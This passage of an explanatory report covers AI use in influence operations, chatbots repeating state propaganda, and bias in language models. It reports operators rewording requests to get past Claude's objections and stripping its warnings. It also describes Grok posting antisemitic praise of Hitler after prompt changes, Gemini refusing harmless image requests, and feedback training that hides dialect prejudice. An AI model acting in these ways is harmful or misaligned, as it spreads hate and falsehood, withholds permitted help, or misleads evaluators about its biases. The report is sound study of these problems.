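However, good writing can help a campaign get distribution. An editor who would have rejected an awkward pitch may accept a fluent one. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI helped the "Bogus Bylines" operators write well enough for legitimate outlets to publish them. He said an Iranian operation would have struggled much more with this a few years ago. His explanation is plausible, but nobody has compared the acceptance rate of these pitches with that of similar pitches written without AI. AI probably helps most when operators have access to an audience but lack fluent English, and least when they have only a collection of new websites.

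AI also reduces the number of people an operation needs. One person in Bangladesh could produce hundreds of false stories, and an advertising agency could run what looked like 70 newsrooms. This makes it practical to attempt campaigns that would not have been worth the wages, even if most of them fail. Counting the failures does not show how often a campaign succeeds.

### What refusals achieved

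The most ambitious operation in OpenAI's February report was a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan it, and the model declined. The same user also had ChatGPT edit status reports on "cyber special operations", which suggested that the campaign had eventually gone ahead without OpenAI's model.

The wider programme seems to have employed at least hundreds of staff, operated thousands of fake accounts and run AI models, especially Chinese ones, on its own computers. Its tactics included forging documents, impersonating US officials and filing bad-faith complaints to get dissidents' social media accounts closed. An organisation of that size could easily plan a campaign without ChatGPT. Most of the evidence comes from one user's reports, and the "Dark Clark" operators show that reports to a superior can be unreliable.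 But OpenAI also found online activity consistent with some of the tactics.

Smaller operators tended to change their requests rather than switch tools. Claude identified one of the Malaysian dossiers as material for political defamation, and separately objected to language that openly suggested psychological warfare. The operators negotiated milder wording and kept building towards the same capability. When Claude pointed out the political criteria in the Central African staff scores, the user gave the criteria neutral names and continued scoring. In a case connected to Russian state media, Claude labelled some claims as unverified, and the user told it to remove the warnings and present everything as confirmed.

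As with fraud, wording a request more mildly makes its purpose harder to see but doesn't make the result less harmful. A refusal that explains its reasons may help a persistent user find such wording. But leaving out the reasons would hurt honest users, who need to know why the model won't help and what they could ask for instead.

One refusal probably mattered more. The user in Bangui wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the user switched to claims from anonymous sources. The propaganda continued, but Claude did not supply its most dangerous part, accusations that could have led to named people being arrested or worse. The user could have added the names afterwards, and Anthropic doesn't say whether that happened.

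Using chatbots also exposed some of these operations. OpenAI could describe the Chinese programme because an insider used ChatGPT as an editor, and it learned much about "Dark Clark" from reports that the operators had asked ChatGPT to write. Linvill said they were trying to save themselves work and that this "helped get them caught". OpenAI would have learned much less if ChatGPT had refused all their requests from the start. The number of refusals is therefore a poor measure of how well a provider deals with propagandists, though this isn't a good argument for helping them in general, since the same help goes to operators whom nobody catches.

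Closing an account also doesn't necessarily end a campaign. Anthropic found the Kenyan tweets after OpenAI told it about a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform, which suggests that the operator had added or switched to another chatbot. Anthropic then removed the account and built a way to detect similar behaviour.

### Small audiences and changed minds

A Breakout rating doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind. An operation's effect on opinion depends on how many people see the content and what share of them it persuades. A chatbot could write very persuasive content and still have almost no political effect if few people read it. For example, an article convincing enough to persuade one reader in 20 would persuade an average of only 0.5 people if ten people read it.

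For this reason, the small audiences of most operations aren't evidence that AI-written propaganda fails to persuade. Experiments in which volunteers agree to read a text or talk with a chatbot can measure persuasion, but they can't show that a covert campaign would work, because the researchers supply the audience. The danger would come from combining persuasive content with a large audience, for instance by giving a persuasive model to a broadcaster or a popular influencer.

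Even a large audience may contain few people left to persuade. The Bangladeshi operator aimed false stories at people who already supported the Awami League, so the main effect, if there was one, was probably to make them angrier or more loyal. In the Peruvian case, OpenAI wrote that the hoax about a school event in Lima "both fed on, and fed into" old tensions between Poles and Ukrainians. A far-right politician who condemned admirers of Bandera probably already held that opinion, but the hoax provided an occasion to express it, which can still matter in politics.

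Some operations don't want a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 paper, argues that the Breakout Scale suits campaigns that try to go viral but is less useful for others. One example is the Iranian opposition network, which Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled group. The network's members had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy the activist's style and then hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise the account was AI-assisted. The impersonators also sent a made-up news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

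Thirty people would be a tiny audience for a news site, but these thirty thought the message came from someone they knew. In the week-long experiment, 22 volunteers came to trust a chatbot more than a human partner, which gives some reason to take such conversations seriously, although the experiment did not involve politics and the chatbot posed as a stranger. A false message that seemed to come from a trusted activist could also endanger people inside Iran, whether or not it changed their opinions. The network's rating of 2 does not account for the recipients' trust or this danger.

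An operation that Anthropic attributes with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates had an even narrower target. Besides running about 300 fake influencer accounts, the user had Claude write testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council, where it would seem to come from independent witnesses to the war in Sudan. Neither speech was to mention the Emirates. Such testimony needs to convince only a few diplomats. In its summary of trends, Anthropic describes the testimony as delivered in a live session, but in its account of the case, Anthropic says it can't confirm that the testimony reached its intended audience. Anthropic rated the operation a 3, mainly because the social media campaign ran on several platforms.

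## False answers given to people who ask about the news

Propagandists can mislead chatbot users who never visit their websites. When someone asks whether a news story is true, the chatbot may search the web and repeat claims from a page written to deceive. This is a case of source contamination.

### Invention and retrieval

A chatbot can make up false information, which researchers call hallucination, or repeat false information it has found. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. The model may lack the information and answer anyway, or it may get the answer wrong despite having access to the right one.

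When a chatbot searches the web for an answer, it can pick up a falsehood that has already been published. In July 2026, researchers asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who had received medical treatment in France had stayed there illegally. The chatbot attributed the claim to a report in the French magazine Le Point. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, Le Point had published no such report. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video that imitated the magazine.

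Chatbots can also pick up false claims from established news outlets. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, social media users took a screenshot from a flight-tracking site as proof that a Chinese cargo plane had secretly flown to Iran. The airline denied it, but the British newspaper The Telegraph and the Australian site News.com.au both carried the claim. Six days after the claim first appeared, six of 11 leading chatbots repeated it as fact, according to *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025), a report from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and catalogues false claims.

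When chatbots from different companies make the same specific mistake, they probably copied it from a source rather than making it up. In August 2025, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots whether Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". The quotation came from a fabricated news report with an AI-generated imitation of Grosu's voice. Six of the chatbots, including Claude, Copilot and Perplexity, repeated it as fact (Euronews, 2025). Several of the six linked to sites in a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda.

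### The Pravda network

Pravda ("truth" in Russian) is a Moscow-based network of about 150 websites. The sites produce little or no original material. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, they republish content from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers while appearing to be independent of one another. About 40 are in Russian and have web addresses that refer to regions of Ukraine, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

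The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), a NewsGuard report. Yet its sites attract almost no genuine traffic, according to Riddle. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, concluded from this in February 2025 that the intended audience was software, and called the tactic "LLM grooming", after large language models. Some evidence suggests that propagandists intend this. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

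The material could reach a chatbot through its training data or, more quickly, through its search tool, because a page can appear in search results soon after publication. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had repeatedly cited Pravda sites, which makes their claims look more respectable and puts them in one of the most popular sources of training data.

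Sadeghi and Blachez reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network about 33% of the time. The chatbots debunked the claims in 48% of cases and gave inconclusive answers in 18%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots with millions of propaganda*. The chatbots may have got the claims from other Russian sites, since the network copies stories already published there.

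### How much did the error rate rise?

Pravda's claims are one part of NewsGuard's testing. In each regular audit since 2024, the company has tested every chatbot on ten false claims, each worded three ways, for a total of 30 prompts per chatbot. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) describes a neutral prompt that asks about the claim, a leading prompt that assumes it is true, and a malicious prompt that tries to get around the chatbot's guardrails.

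The best-known result comes from NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of prompts that chatbots answered with a false claim rose from 18% to 35%, while the share they left unanswered fell from 31% to zero. Because an unanswered prompt can't produce a false claim, the last column of the table gives the error rate among answered prompts only, calculated from NewsGuard's figures for four audits.

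| Audit | False | Unanswered | Debunked | False share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

In August 2024, the chatbots answered 69 of every 100 prompts and got 18 wrong. A year later they answered all 100 and got 35 wrong. The number of wrong answers nearly doubled, but the error rate among answered prompts rose by about a third, from 26% to 35%. Correct answers also increased, from 51 to 65 in every 100 prompts.

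Whether the chatbots got better or worse depends on how unanswered prompts are counted. NewsGuard (2025) acknowledges that its broader fail rate, which includes them, fell from 49% to 35%, but the company's headline was that the rate of false answers had nearly doubled. NewsGuard has a commercial reason to stress the problem, since it supplies data for AI companies' guardrails and advertises in its *Monthly AI False Claims Monitor* that its testing cuts failures "by two thirds or more". This is a reason to calculate the broader rate as well, though not to doubt the counts.

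A more serious weakness is that each audit rests on only ten claims. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) put the rate of false answers at 20%, and a month later it was 35%. Some chatbots had new versions by then, but much of the jump probably came from the change of claims. If a claim has fooled several newspapers, as the one about the cargo plane did, many chatbots will get it wrong, so 300 answers about ten claims contain much less information than 300 answers about 300 claims. If NewsGuard had compared August 2024 with July 2025, it would have found that the error rate among questions the chatbots answered fell from 26% to 21%.

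Results for individual companies need the same caution. Gemini's rate rose from 7% (two false answers out of 30) to 17% (five) over the year. Larger gaps are harder to attribute to chance. In August 2025, Claude gave three false answers out of 30, while Pi, Inflection's chatbot, gave 17.

The 35% average also combines prompts from people who want the truth with prompts from people who want a lie. A chatbot that writes a false story for a propagandist has failed, but that failure is misuse, and a reader who asks an honest question never sees it. In August 2025, the share of neutral and leading prompts that drew a falsehood could have been anywhere from 2.5%, if the chatbots complied with every malicious prompt, to 52.5%, if they resisted every one. Both extremes are unlikely, but the range is wide for a figure that newspapers quoted as the risk of asking a chatbot about the news.

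NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), which covered 11 chatbots and ten new claims, put the rate at a little over 28% in January 2026. That is well within the range of the 2025 results, so the audits don't show a clear trend since then.

### Chatbots against search engines

People who don't ask a chatbot usually use a search engine, but NewsGuard's regular audits don't include search engines. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested both. They took 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, and wrote a neutral and a leading question about each. NewsGuard put the 30 questions to the six chatbots that Americans use most. NPR ran them through Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex, and graded all the results.

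On average, the chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three quarters of the time. To count as a debunk, an answer had to be correct from the start, analyse the claim or its sources accurately and reach the correct conclusion. NPR classed answers that did only some of this as "muddled" and counted them as failures.

NPR compared chatbots with search engines only on the worst cases, in which nothing challenged the falsehood. Chatbots had fewer of these, even though the test was lenient toward search engines. A page of results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically, so one good link was enough to pass, even though a user might well have clicked on another.

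The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the ordinary links below them. Google's summaries still debunked most of the falsehoods, but Bing's, which appeared for fewer than half of the questions, failed more often than not. Because the two differed so much, judging AI answers in general by either one could be misleading.

It is tempting to put NPR's result next to NewsGuard's 35% and conclude that chatbots have improved. They may have, but the two tests differ in too many ways to say so:

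- NPR asked no malicious questions, and it left out Pi and Perplexity, which had the highest rates of false claims in August 2025. Both choices would make the chatbots look better.
- NPR counted muddled answers as failures, which would make them look worse.
- Some of NPR's falsehoods were seven months old, so fact-checkers had had time to respond. NewsGuard's June 2025 audit used claims that had spread that same month.
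- All of NPR's falsehoods served a foreign government, while NewsGuard also tests claims about health, companies and domestic politics.

The NPR test also covered only 15 narratives. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, has audited some of the same chatbots on similar claims and found a similar range of failure rates, which makes NPR's result easier to trust. Google objected that such questions are "rare" and that many of the answers marked as failures contained useful context. Google is probably right that few people ask about Ukrainian monasteries on a given day. But only the companies know what people ask, and they haven't published figures that would show how often users get false answers.

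### Planted pages or missing ones

Alyukov and colleagues think the fear of LLM grooming is exaggerated. They also criticise NewsGuard's Pravda report for relying on obscure prompts and for not separating claims that chatbots repeated from claims that they flagged as disinformation. In April 2025 they tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok with 13 questions about Kremlin-linked claims, asking each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

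They attribute most of these citations to data voids, topics that reliable sources barely cover. On an obscure question, a propaganda site may be the only source the search tool can find. The answers fit this explanation. Links to Pravda appeared only in answers to narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervised 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia, and never in answers to broad ones, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine.

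Their figures contain more evidence against grooming. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers but never cited Pravda, while Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers that cited it. If Pravda's pages had caused most of the errors, the chatbot that cited Pravda most should also have given the most false answers. Gemini could still have absorbed the claims in training without leaving a link, and a study of this size can't rule that out.

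The two explanations overlap. Every invented event starts out as a data void, because honest newspapers don't report things that never happened. Until a fact-checker takes up the story, the only pages about it are false. A void therefore helps explain why planting a story can work, but it doesn't show that nobody planted it. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could aim at voids but argue that Pravda doesn't, since it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject. This is a good argument about Pravda's intentions, but it matters less to the user, because three million articles will fill many voids by accident.

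Other operations may choose their targets more carefully. OECD's *Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets AI Systems via Fake Websites* (2026) describes "Project 2026", in which the Kremlin-linked Social Design Agency created thousands of fake sites and copies of Wikipedia to mislead chatbots. This OECD summary is weak evidence because it is AI-generated, and it does not measure whether the project worked.

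The largest study so far suggests that Pravda is a minor part of the problem. Researchers at the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga put 54 questions to Claude, Gemini and the search products of OpenAI and Google for ten weeks around Latvia's parliamentary election of October 3, 2026. They asked in Latvian, Russian and English and collected 18,263 answers. Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026) reports that Pravda's 150 disguised websites received 1% of the references to sources that a hostile state owned or influenced. Chatbots cited openly Russian institutions, such as the foreign ministry and the news agency Sputnik, far more often.

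The language of the question made a large difference:

| Language of the question | Answers citing a source that a hostile state owned or influenced | Answers citing a source that a hostile state owned |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 34.6% | 17.8% |
| English | 9.8% | 6.6% |
| Latvian | 4.0% | 1.4% |

The first column depends on the researchers' judgement. The most cited source was bb.lv, a Russian-language outlet in Latvia that they classed as following Kremlin narratives. But the gap is as wide in the second column, which counts only ownership. It is also consistent, since 52 of the 54 questions drew more hostile sources in Russian than in Latvian. NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025) had found a similar problem with accuracy. It tested ten chatbots in seven languages, and more than half of the answers in Russian and Chinese were false or missing.

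In a parallel study of Sweden's election, hostile sources appeared in 20.9% of answers in Russian but in less than 1% of answers in Arabic or Somali. A lack of reliable material in a language can't be the whole explanation, because Somali surely has less good reporting on Swedish politics than Russian does. The difference is that Russia has spent decades publishing for Russian speakers abroad, so a search in Russian finds a great deal of its material.

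An answer that cites a hostile source can still be true, and most of the answers that the researchers could check against facts were accurate. The danger is greater with questions about history, language policy and minority rights, where hostile sources appeared most often. The share reached 80% for the question of whether Latvia discriminates against Russian speakers. An answer to that question can mislead through its choice of facts even if all its statements are true.

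### What the model knows without searching

In June 2026, the Institute of the Estonian Language published a benchmark that tests AI models without web search. According to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*, the institute asked 60 models 75 questions based on 14 Russian propaganda narratives, in three languages. Some questions were neutral, some biased and some manipulative. Each answer got a score from 1 to 5, where 1 meant repeating Russian talking points.

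Anthropic's models took the top places, with Claude Fable 5 first on an overall score of 95.2. Another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the answers. A judge may favour answers that resemble its own, so the exact ranking calls for caution, although disinformation experts from Propastop validated the grading and Nvidia's and Alibaba's models came next. The French company Mistral's models finished in the bottom third. *New report raises concerns over Russian propaganda spread by Europe’s flagship AI* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the institute judged all four Mistral models it tested likely to use Russian propaganda.

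BNN's *Pētījums* (2026) found weaknesses only when questions were loaded or deliberately sought biased material. In some cases, such wording almost doubled the chance of a propaganda-style answer. The best models did about equally well in Estonian, English and Russian, while cheaper and open-weight ones did noticeably worse in Russian. This matters to public institutions that can use only open-weight models, because they can't solve the problem by paying for a better model.

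Mistral might object that people use its consumer product, not a raw model. It drew this distinction when the think tank Demos published a separate test of several companies' models, Euronews (2026) reports. The point is fair, but it doesn't necessarily favour Mistral, because search can lead a weak model to the fact-check it needs or a strong one to a page from Sputnik.

### Refusals, redirects and corrections

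Declining to answer is the oldest guardrail against false news. Most chatbots available in 2024 were trained to decline most questions about news and politics. By August 2025, the chatbots in NewsGuard's audit declined none, mainly because developers had trained them to respond to more prompts and given them web search. The drawback of declining is that people who get no answer may turn to a search engine, where NPR's results suggest they may do worse. Declining makes most sense in the first hours of a breaking story, when there may be no accurate report for the chatbot to find.

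When users ask how to vote, a provider can refer them to another source, as Anthropic did with its banner for American voters in 2024. This works for questions with one official, published answer, such as a registration deadline, but not for a question about who shelled a monastery, where the governments involved contradict each other.

A chatbot may rely on an inappropriate source even for simple facts. In the Latvian study, Claude described Latvia's electoral system using material from Russia's Central Election Commission, although Latvian officials publish the same information. A product rule that sends questions about voting procedure to the country's own election authority would have avoided this.

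Companies can also change which sources the search tool uses. Hostile sources appeared in 57.5% of Gemini's Russian-language answers about the Latvian election, 41.4% of Claude's and 16.8% of those from OpenAI's search product. All three could search the same web, so the difference must come largely from how each company built its product. Shortly before the election, Claude almost completely stopped citing Sputnik Latvia and the Russian news agency RIA Novosti, which may mean that Anthropic changed a filter. If so, Anthropic removed two of the most obvious sources in weeks or less.

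Citations are supposed to let users judge answers for themselves. They help careful readers, but only 5.4% of the answers that cited the most frequently used hostile state media identified them as such. A trusted name can also mislead, since anyone who trusts Le Point would have trusted Meta AI's answer about the Ukrainian soldiers. A link doesn't guarantee that the page supports the text, either. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries. Most of these claims lacked a citation, and a small fraction were fabricated.

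A chatbot can help a misled user most by correcting the question. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June 2026, Kremlin-aligned accounts blamed Ukraine, and NPR tested chatbots with a question about why Ukraine had bombed it. To answer well, a model has to check whether the event happened before explaining why. All six chatbots and Google's summary did so. Wack and other researchers found that models may do much better on such questions after training on fact-checking articles.

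A chatbot's answer has to give the correction early. Meta AI told the person asking about Ukrainian soldiers that it couldn't find official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph and again at the end. Wack doubts that such late caveats are "the loophole that a lot of these companies may think". Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy at the University of Washington, Bothell, recommends asking the chatbot to look at the evidence and try again, which usually produces a better answer. That advice helps people who already have doubts, but someone who has just read five confident paragraphs may not think to question them.

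When other safeguards fail, companies change how their products respond to individual questions. After NPR shared its failed searches with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them, and Google said it had updated some of its responses. These fixes protect people who later ask the same questions, but someone has to notice each new false story before a company can fix the responses to it.

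## Bias: hateful output, stereotypes and political slant

People call a chatbot biased when it misleads through its choice of facts, when it praises Hitler, and when it rates a job applicant lower because of how they write. These problems have different causes and need different remedies.

Hateful output is text that abuses or threatens a group of people, and users often provoke it deliberately. Stereotypes are assumptions about groups that a model picks up from its training text, usually without anyone intending it. They can lower the score a model gives someone even when its output contains no offensive words. A political slant is a tendency to favour one side's opinions, facts or vocabulary. It can come from the training text, from how developers grade answers during training, or from a provider deliberately steering the model.

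### Tay and Grok

In March 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter. Within 24 hours, users had baited it into racist and antisemitic statements, including praise of Hitler, and Microsoft took it down and apologised, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Engadget's *Microsoft shows what it learned from its Tay AI's racist tirade* (2016) reports that the company had stress-tested Tay but admitted a "critical oversight" after a dedicated group of users exploited a weakness that made the chatbot repeat vile statements. Microsoft set out to fix the weakness and said it would have to test such systems with large groups, sometimes in public.

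Users of X, Musk's social network, can also tag Grok in a post and get a public reply. Over the July 4 weekend in 2025, xAI, Grok's developer, changed the chatbot's published system prompt. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that the new version told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as those claims were well substantiated.

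On July 8, a troll account under the name Steinberg mocked children who had died in a flood in Texas. Grok treated the surname as part of a pattern of Jewish hostility to white people. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, it named Hitler, and later called itself "MechaHitler". Neo-Nazi accounts then got Grok to recommend a second Holocaust. By that afternoon, Grok had stopped posting text.

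Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which puts much of the responsibility on users. A few days later, xAI blamed its own instructions. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes the company's statement that the cause was an update to code separate from the language model, which was active for 16 hours. The update had brought back old instructions. Willison (2025) reproduces lines in which xAI told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and that it should reflect the tone and context of the post, reply like a human and be engaging. The company said it had identified these lines by ablation, or removing parts of a system to see which ones change its behaviour. It concluded that they had led Grok to reinforce whatever hatred a thread already contained.

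This leaves some doubt about whether the weekend's "politically incorrect" line was to blame, as many reports had said. A 16-hour update fits a sudden outbreak on a Tuesday better than a line in place since the weekend. But the update's line about offending the politically correct is so similar to the weekend's line that both may have contributed. xAI deleted the weekend's line on July 8 and later restored it, according to Tech Edition's *Grok chatbot now barred from referencing Elon Musk or calling itself Hitler*. xAI also removed the old code, reworked the system and said it would block hate speech before Grok posted it.

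Tay and Grok failed in much the same way, by copying hostile users. Microsoft had overlooked that weakness in Tay, whereas xAI had instructed Grok to copy users. X already had many neo-Nazi users the week before, so the change in instructions probably explains the timing of Grok's hateful output. Users then made it much worse. The instructions contained no antisemitic memes, so Grok had presumably learned those from its training text, which included posts on X.

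An earlier incident shows that a provider's instructions can cause biased output even when users do nothing to provoke it. In May 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball, animals and taxes. xAI attributed this to an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt and began publishing its prompts.

### Prejudice against a dialect

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of stereotypes in chatbots, looked for racism in answers that never mention race. The researchers took 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of people enslaved in the United States, and paired each with a version in standard American English that meant the same. For example, they paired a tweet beginning "I be so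 happy" with a version beginning "I am so happy". They put each text into a sentence such as "A person who says ... tends to be" and measured how likely 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, were to continue with various adjectives.

GPT-4 associated the dialect most strongly with the words suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude and ignorant. When the researchers asked it openly about African Americans, its top words were passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic and brilliant.

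The researchers also set up imaginary trials in which the only evidence was a text the defendant had written. The models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. No court decides cases this way, but employers do judge people by their writing, and the models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs.

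Hofmann and colleagues published the study in *Nature* in August 2024 as *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. The models are now old, but the comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 is relevant to guardrails more generally. OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 further on human feedback (people's ratings of its answers). The table shows how favourable each model's top adjectives were, on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

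| What the model responded to | GPT-3 (no human feedback) | GPT-3.5 (human feedback) |
|---|---|---|
| An open question about African Americans | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| A text in African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Human feedback made the open answers much more positive but had no clear effect on the hidden associations, so the gap between the two more than doubled. Hofmann and colleagues describe this as teaching models to conceal their racism. A less dramatic description would be that developers penalised openly racist statements but did not check for prejudice against a dialect. A test made up only of direct questions about Black people would have given the model an excellent result.

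Later research suggests how other parts of training may contribute. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites findings that the dialect makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major training datasets, partly because filters disproportionately remove it. Reward models, which imitate human raters and grade answers during training, were on average 4% less accurate for texts in the dialect and often scored standard English higher.

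Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) still found this prejudice in the models they tested for *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*. They asked three models to rate each tweet in the same 2,019 pairs from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness. The models generally gave the standard versions better scores, and the gap usually grew when the models were shown both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect was about 52% larger in side-by-side comparisons. Some other versions of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, did not consistently show this increase.

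The difference in determination was close to zero when the models rated tweets separately. Side-by-side comparison matters because many people would use a chatbot that way to choose between applicants. A manager might paste in two cover letters and ask which is better. However, the largest gaps were for traits such as articulation and lack of sophistication, where a model may partly be responding to how formal the text is. The results for intelligence are harder to excuse, since the two tweets expressed the same thought.

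Kondapally and colleagues also told the models which dialect each tweet was in. In the side-by-side test, this made the bias worse in two of the three models. The researchers present this as evidence against the view that training has reduced open prejudice. But their result doesn't necessarily contradict the one from 2024, because they named a dialect rather than a race. A model could have learned to describe African Americans favourably and still give low marks to a text labelled as African American English.

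The same researchers tried to remove the bias by training a small Llama model to give both versions of a tweet the same scores. When the model rated each tweet separately, the gap shrank for about half of the traits but widened for others, including intelligence. The improvement was even less reliable when it compared two tweets directly.

### When the correction goes too far

Names can produce the opposite result from dialect. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models on short self-introductions that were identical except for the name. All 19 rated people with Arab names as more employable than people with white names, and the difference was statistically significant in 12. The models also slightly favoured Black names, but not significantly in any single model. Employability was the only trait on which the models consistently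 favoured minorities.

Other hiring tests found mixed effects. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an audit with more than 360,000 randomised résumés, in which leading models gave lower scores to Black men but higher ones to Black women. This may be because developers trained models not to discriminate by the cues that testers usually check, such as names, and sometimes overcorrected. A single figure for "racial bias" would average these opposite errors together, even though they hurt different people.

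Google's Gemini was the most visible example of a correction for bias that went too far. In February 2024, Google added a feature that generated pictures of people. Users soon found that it produced Black Vikings and Black Nazi soldiers (Gizmodo, 2024) and seemed to refuse to show white people. Google paused the feature about three weeks after launch.

In Raghavan (2024), *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, a Google executive gave two causes for the feature's errors. Google had tuned it to show a range of people, because its users come from all over the world and may not want a picture of football players to show only one ethnicity. But the tuning didn't allow for requests that clearly should not produce a range. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan said Google had not meant it to refuse pictures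 of any group or to get history wrong, and promised extensive testing before the feature returned.

Google was trying to correct a real problem. If most pictures of doctors in the training data show white men, a model that copies the data will mostly show white men when users ask for a doctor. Google's correction works for this request because a doctor can be of any ethnicity, but it fails for a German soldier in 1943 because the date and place largely determine the ethnicity, even if the user doesn't mention it. A better correction would have to tell these requests apart, which requires some knowledge of history as well as a rule about representation.

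Even for the doctor, Google has to choose. It could copy the training data, match the share of each ethnic group among doctors in the user's country, match the world's population, or ask the user. Each option will look biased to someone, but some are still better than others. Google itself doesn't defend its images of Black Nazi soldiers, and almost nobody else does.

### How companies measure political slant

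Older tests of political bias often gave models multiple-choice questions about their opinions. OpinionQA, from researchers at Stanford and Columbia, compares models' answers with public opinion polls. The researchers found that some models mostly express the dominant views of certain groups, according to Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models*. This comparison shows whose opinions a model resembles, but few people use chatbots to answer opinion polls.

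OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) describes a test using more ordinary questions. The company chose 100 topics, such as immigration and parenting, and wrote five questions on each, ranging from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. On border policy, for example, the charged liberal question refers to "racist border militarization", while the charged conservative one describes the country as being invaded and asks why the military isn't used.

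Another model, GPT-5 thinking, scored the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1. It looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the slant of the question
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than another where several legitimate views exist
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason

OpenAI reported worst-case bias scores of 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3, and said that GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30% compared with these older models. Neutral and mildly slanted questions drew little bias, while charged ones drew a moderate amount. The most common faults were personal opinions, one-sided coverage and amplification. Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones. This might reflect a slant in the models, but the questions on the two sides aren't exact mirror images, so the liberal ones might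 instead have been more provocative.

The company also applied the method to real conversations and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The figure is low partly because it includes responses unrelated to politics, such as recipes and computer code. If one response in 100 dealt with politics, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 1% of political responses were biased. The test of the prompts also excluded web search, where the choice of sources can bias an answer, as it did for questions in Russian about Latvia.

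A month later, Anthropic published *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), which describes a test using paired prompts. Each pair asks for the same kind of help for opposing sides, such as an essay in favour of Democratic healthcare policy and one in favour of the Republican alternative. The test used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the model had helped both sides with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score.

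| Model | Even-handedness | Tested with a system prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
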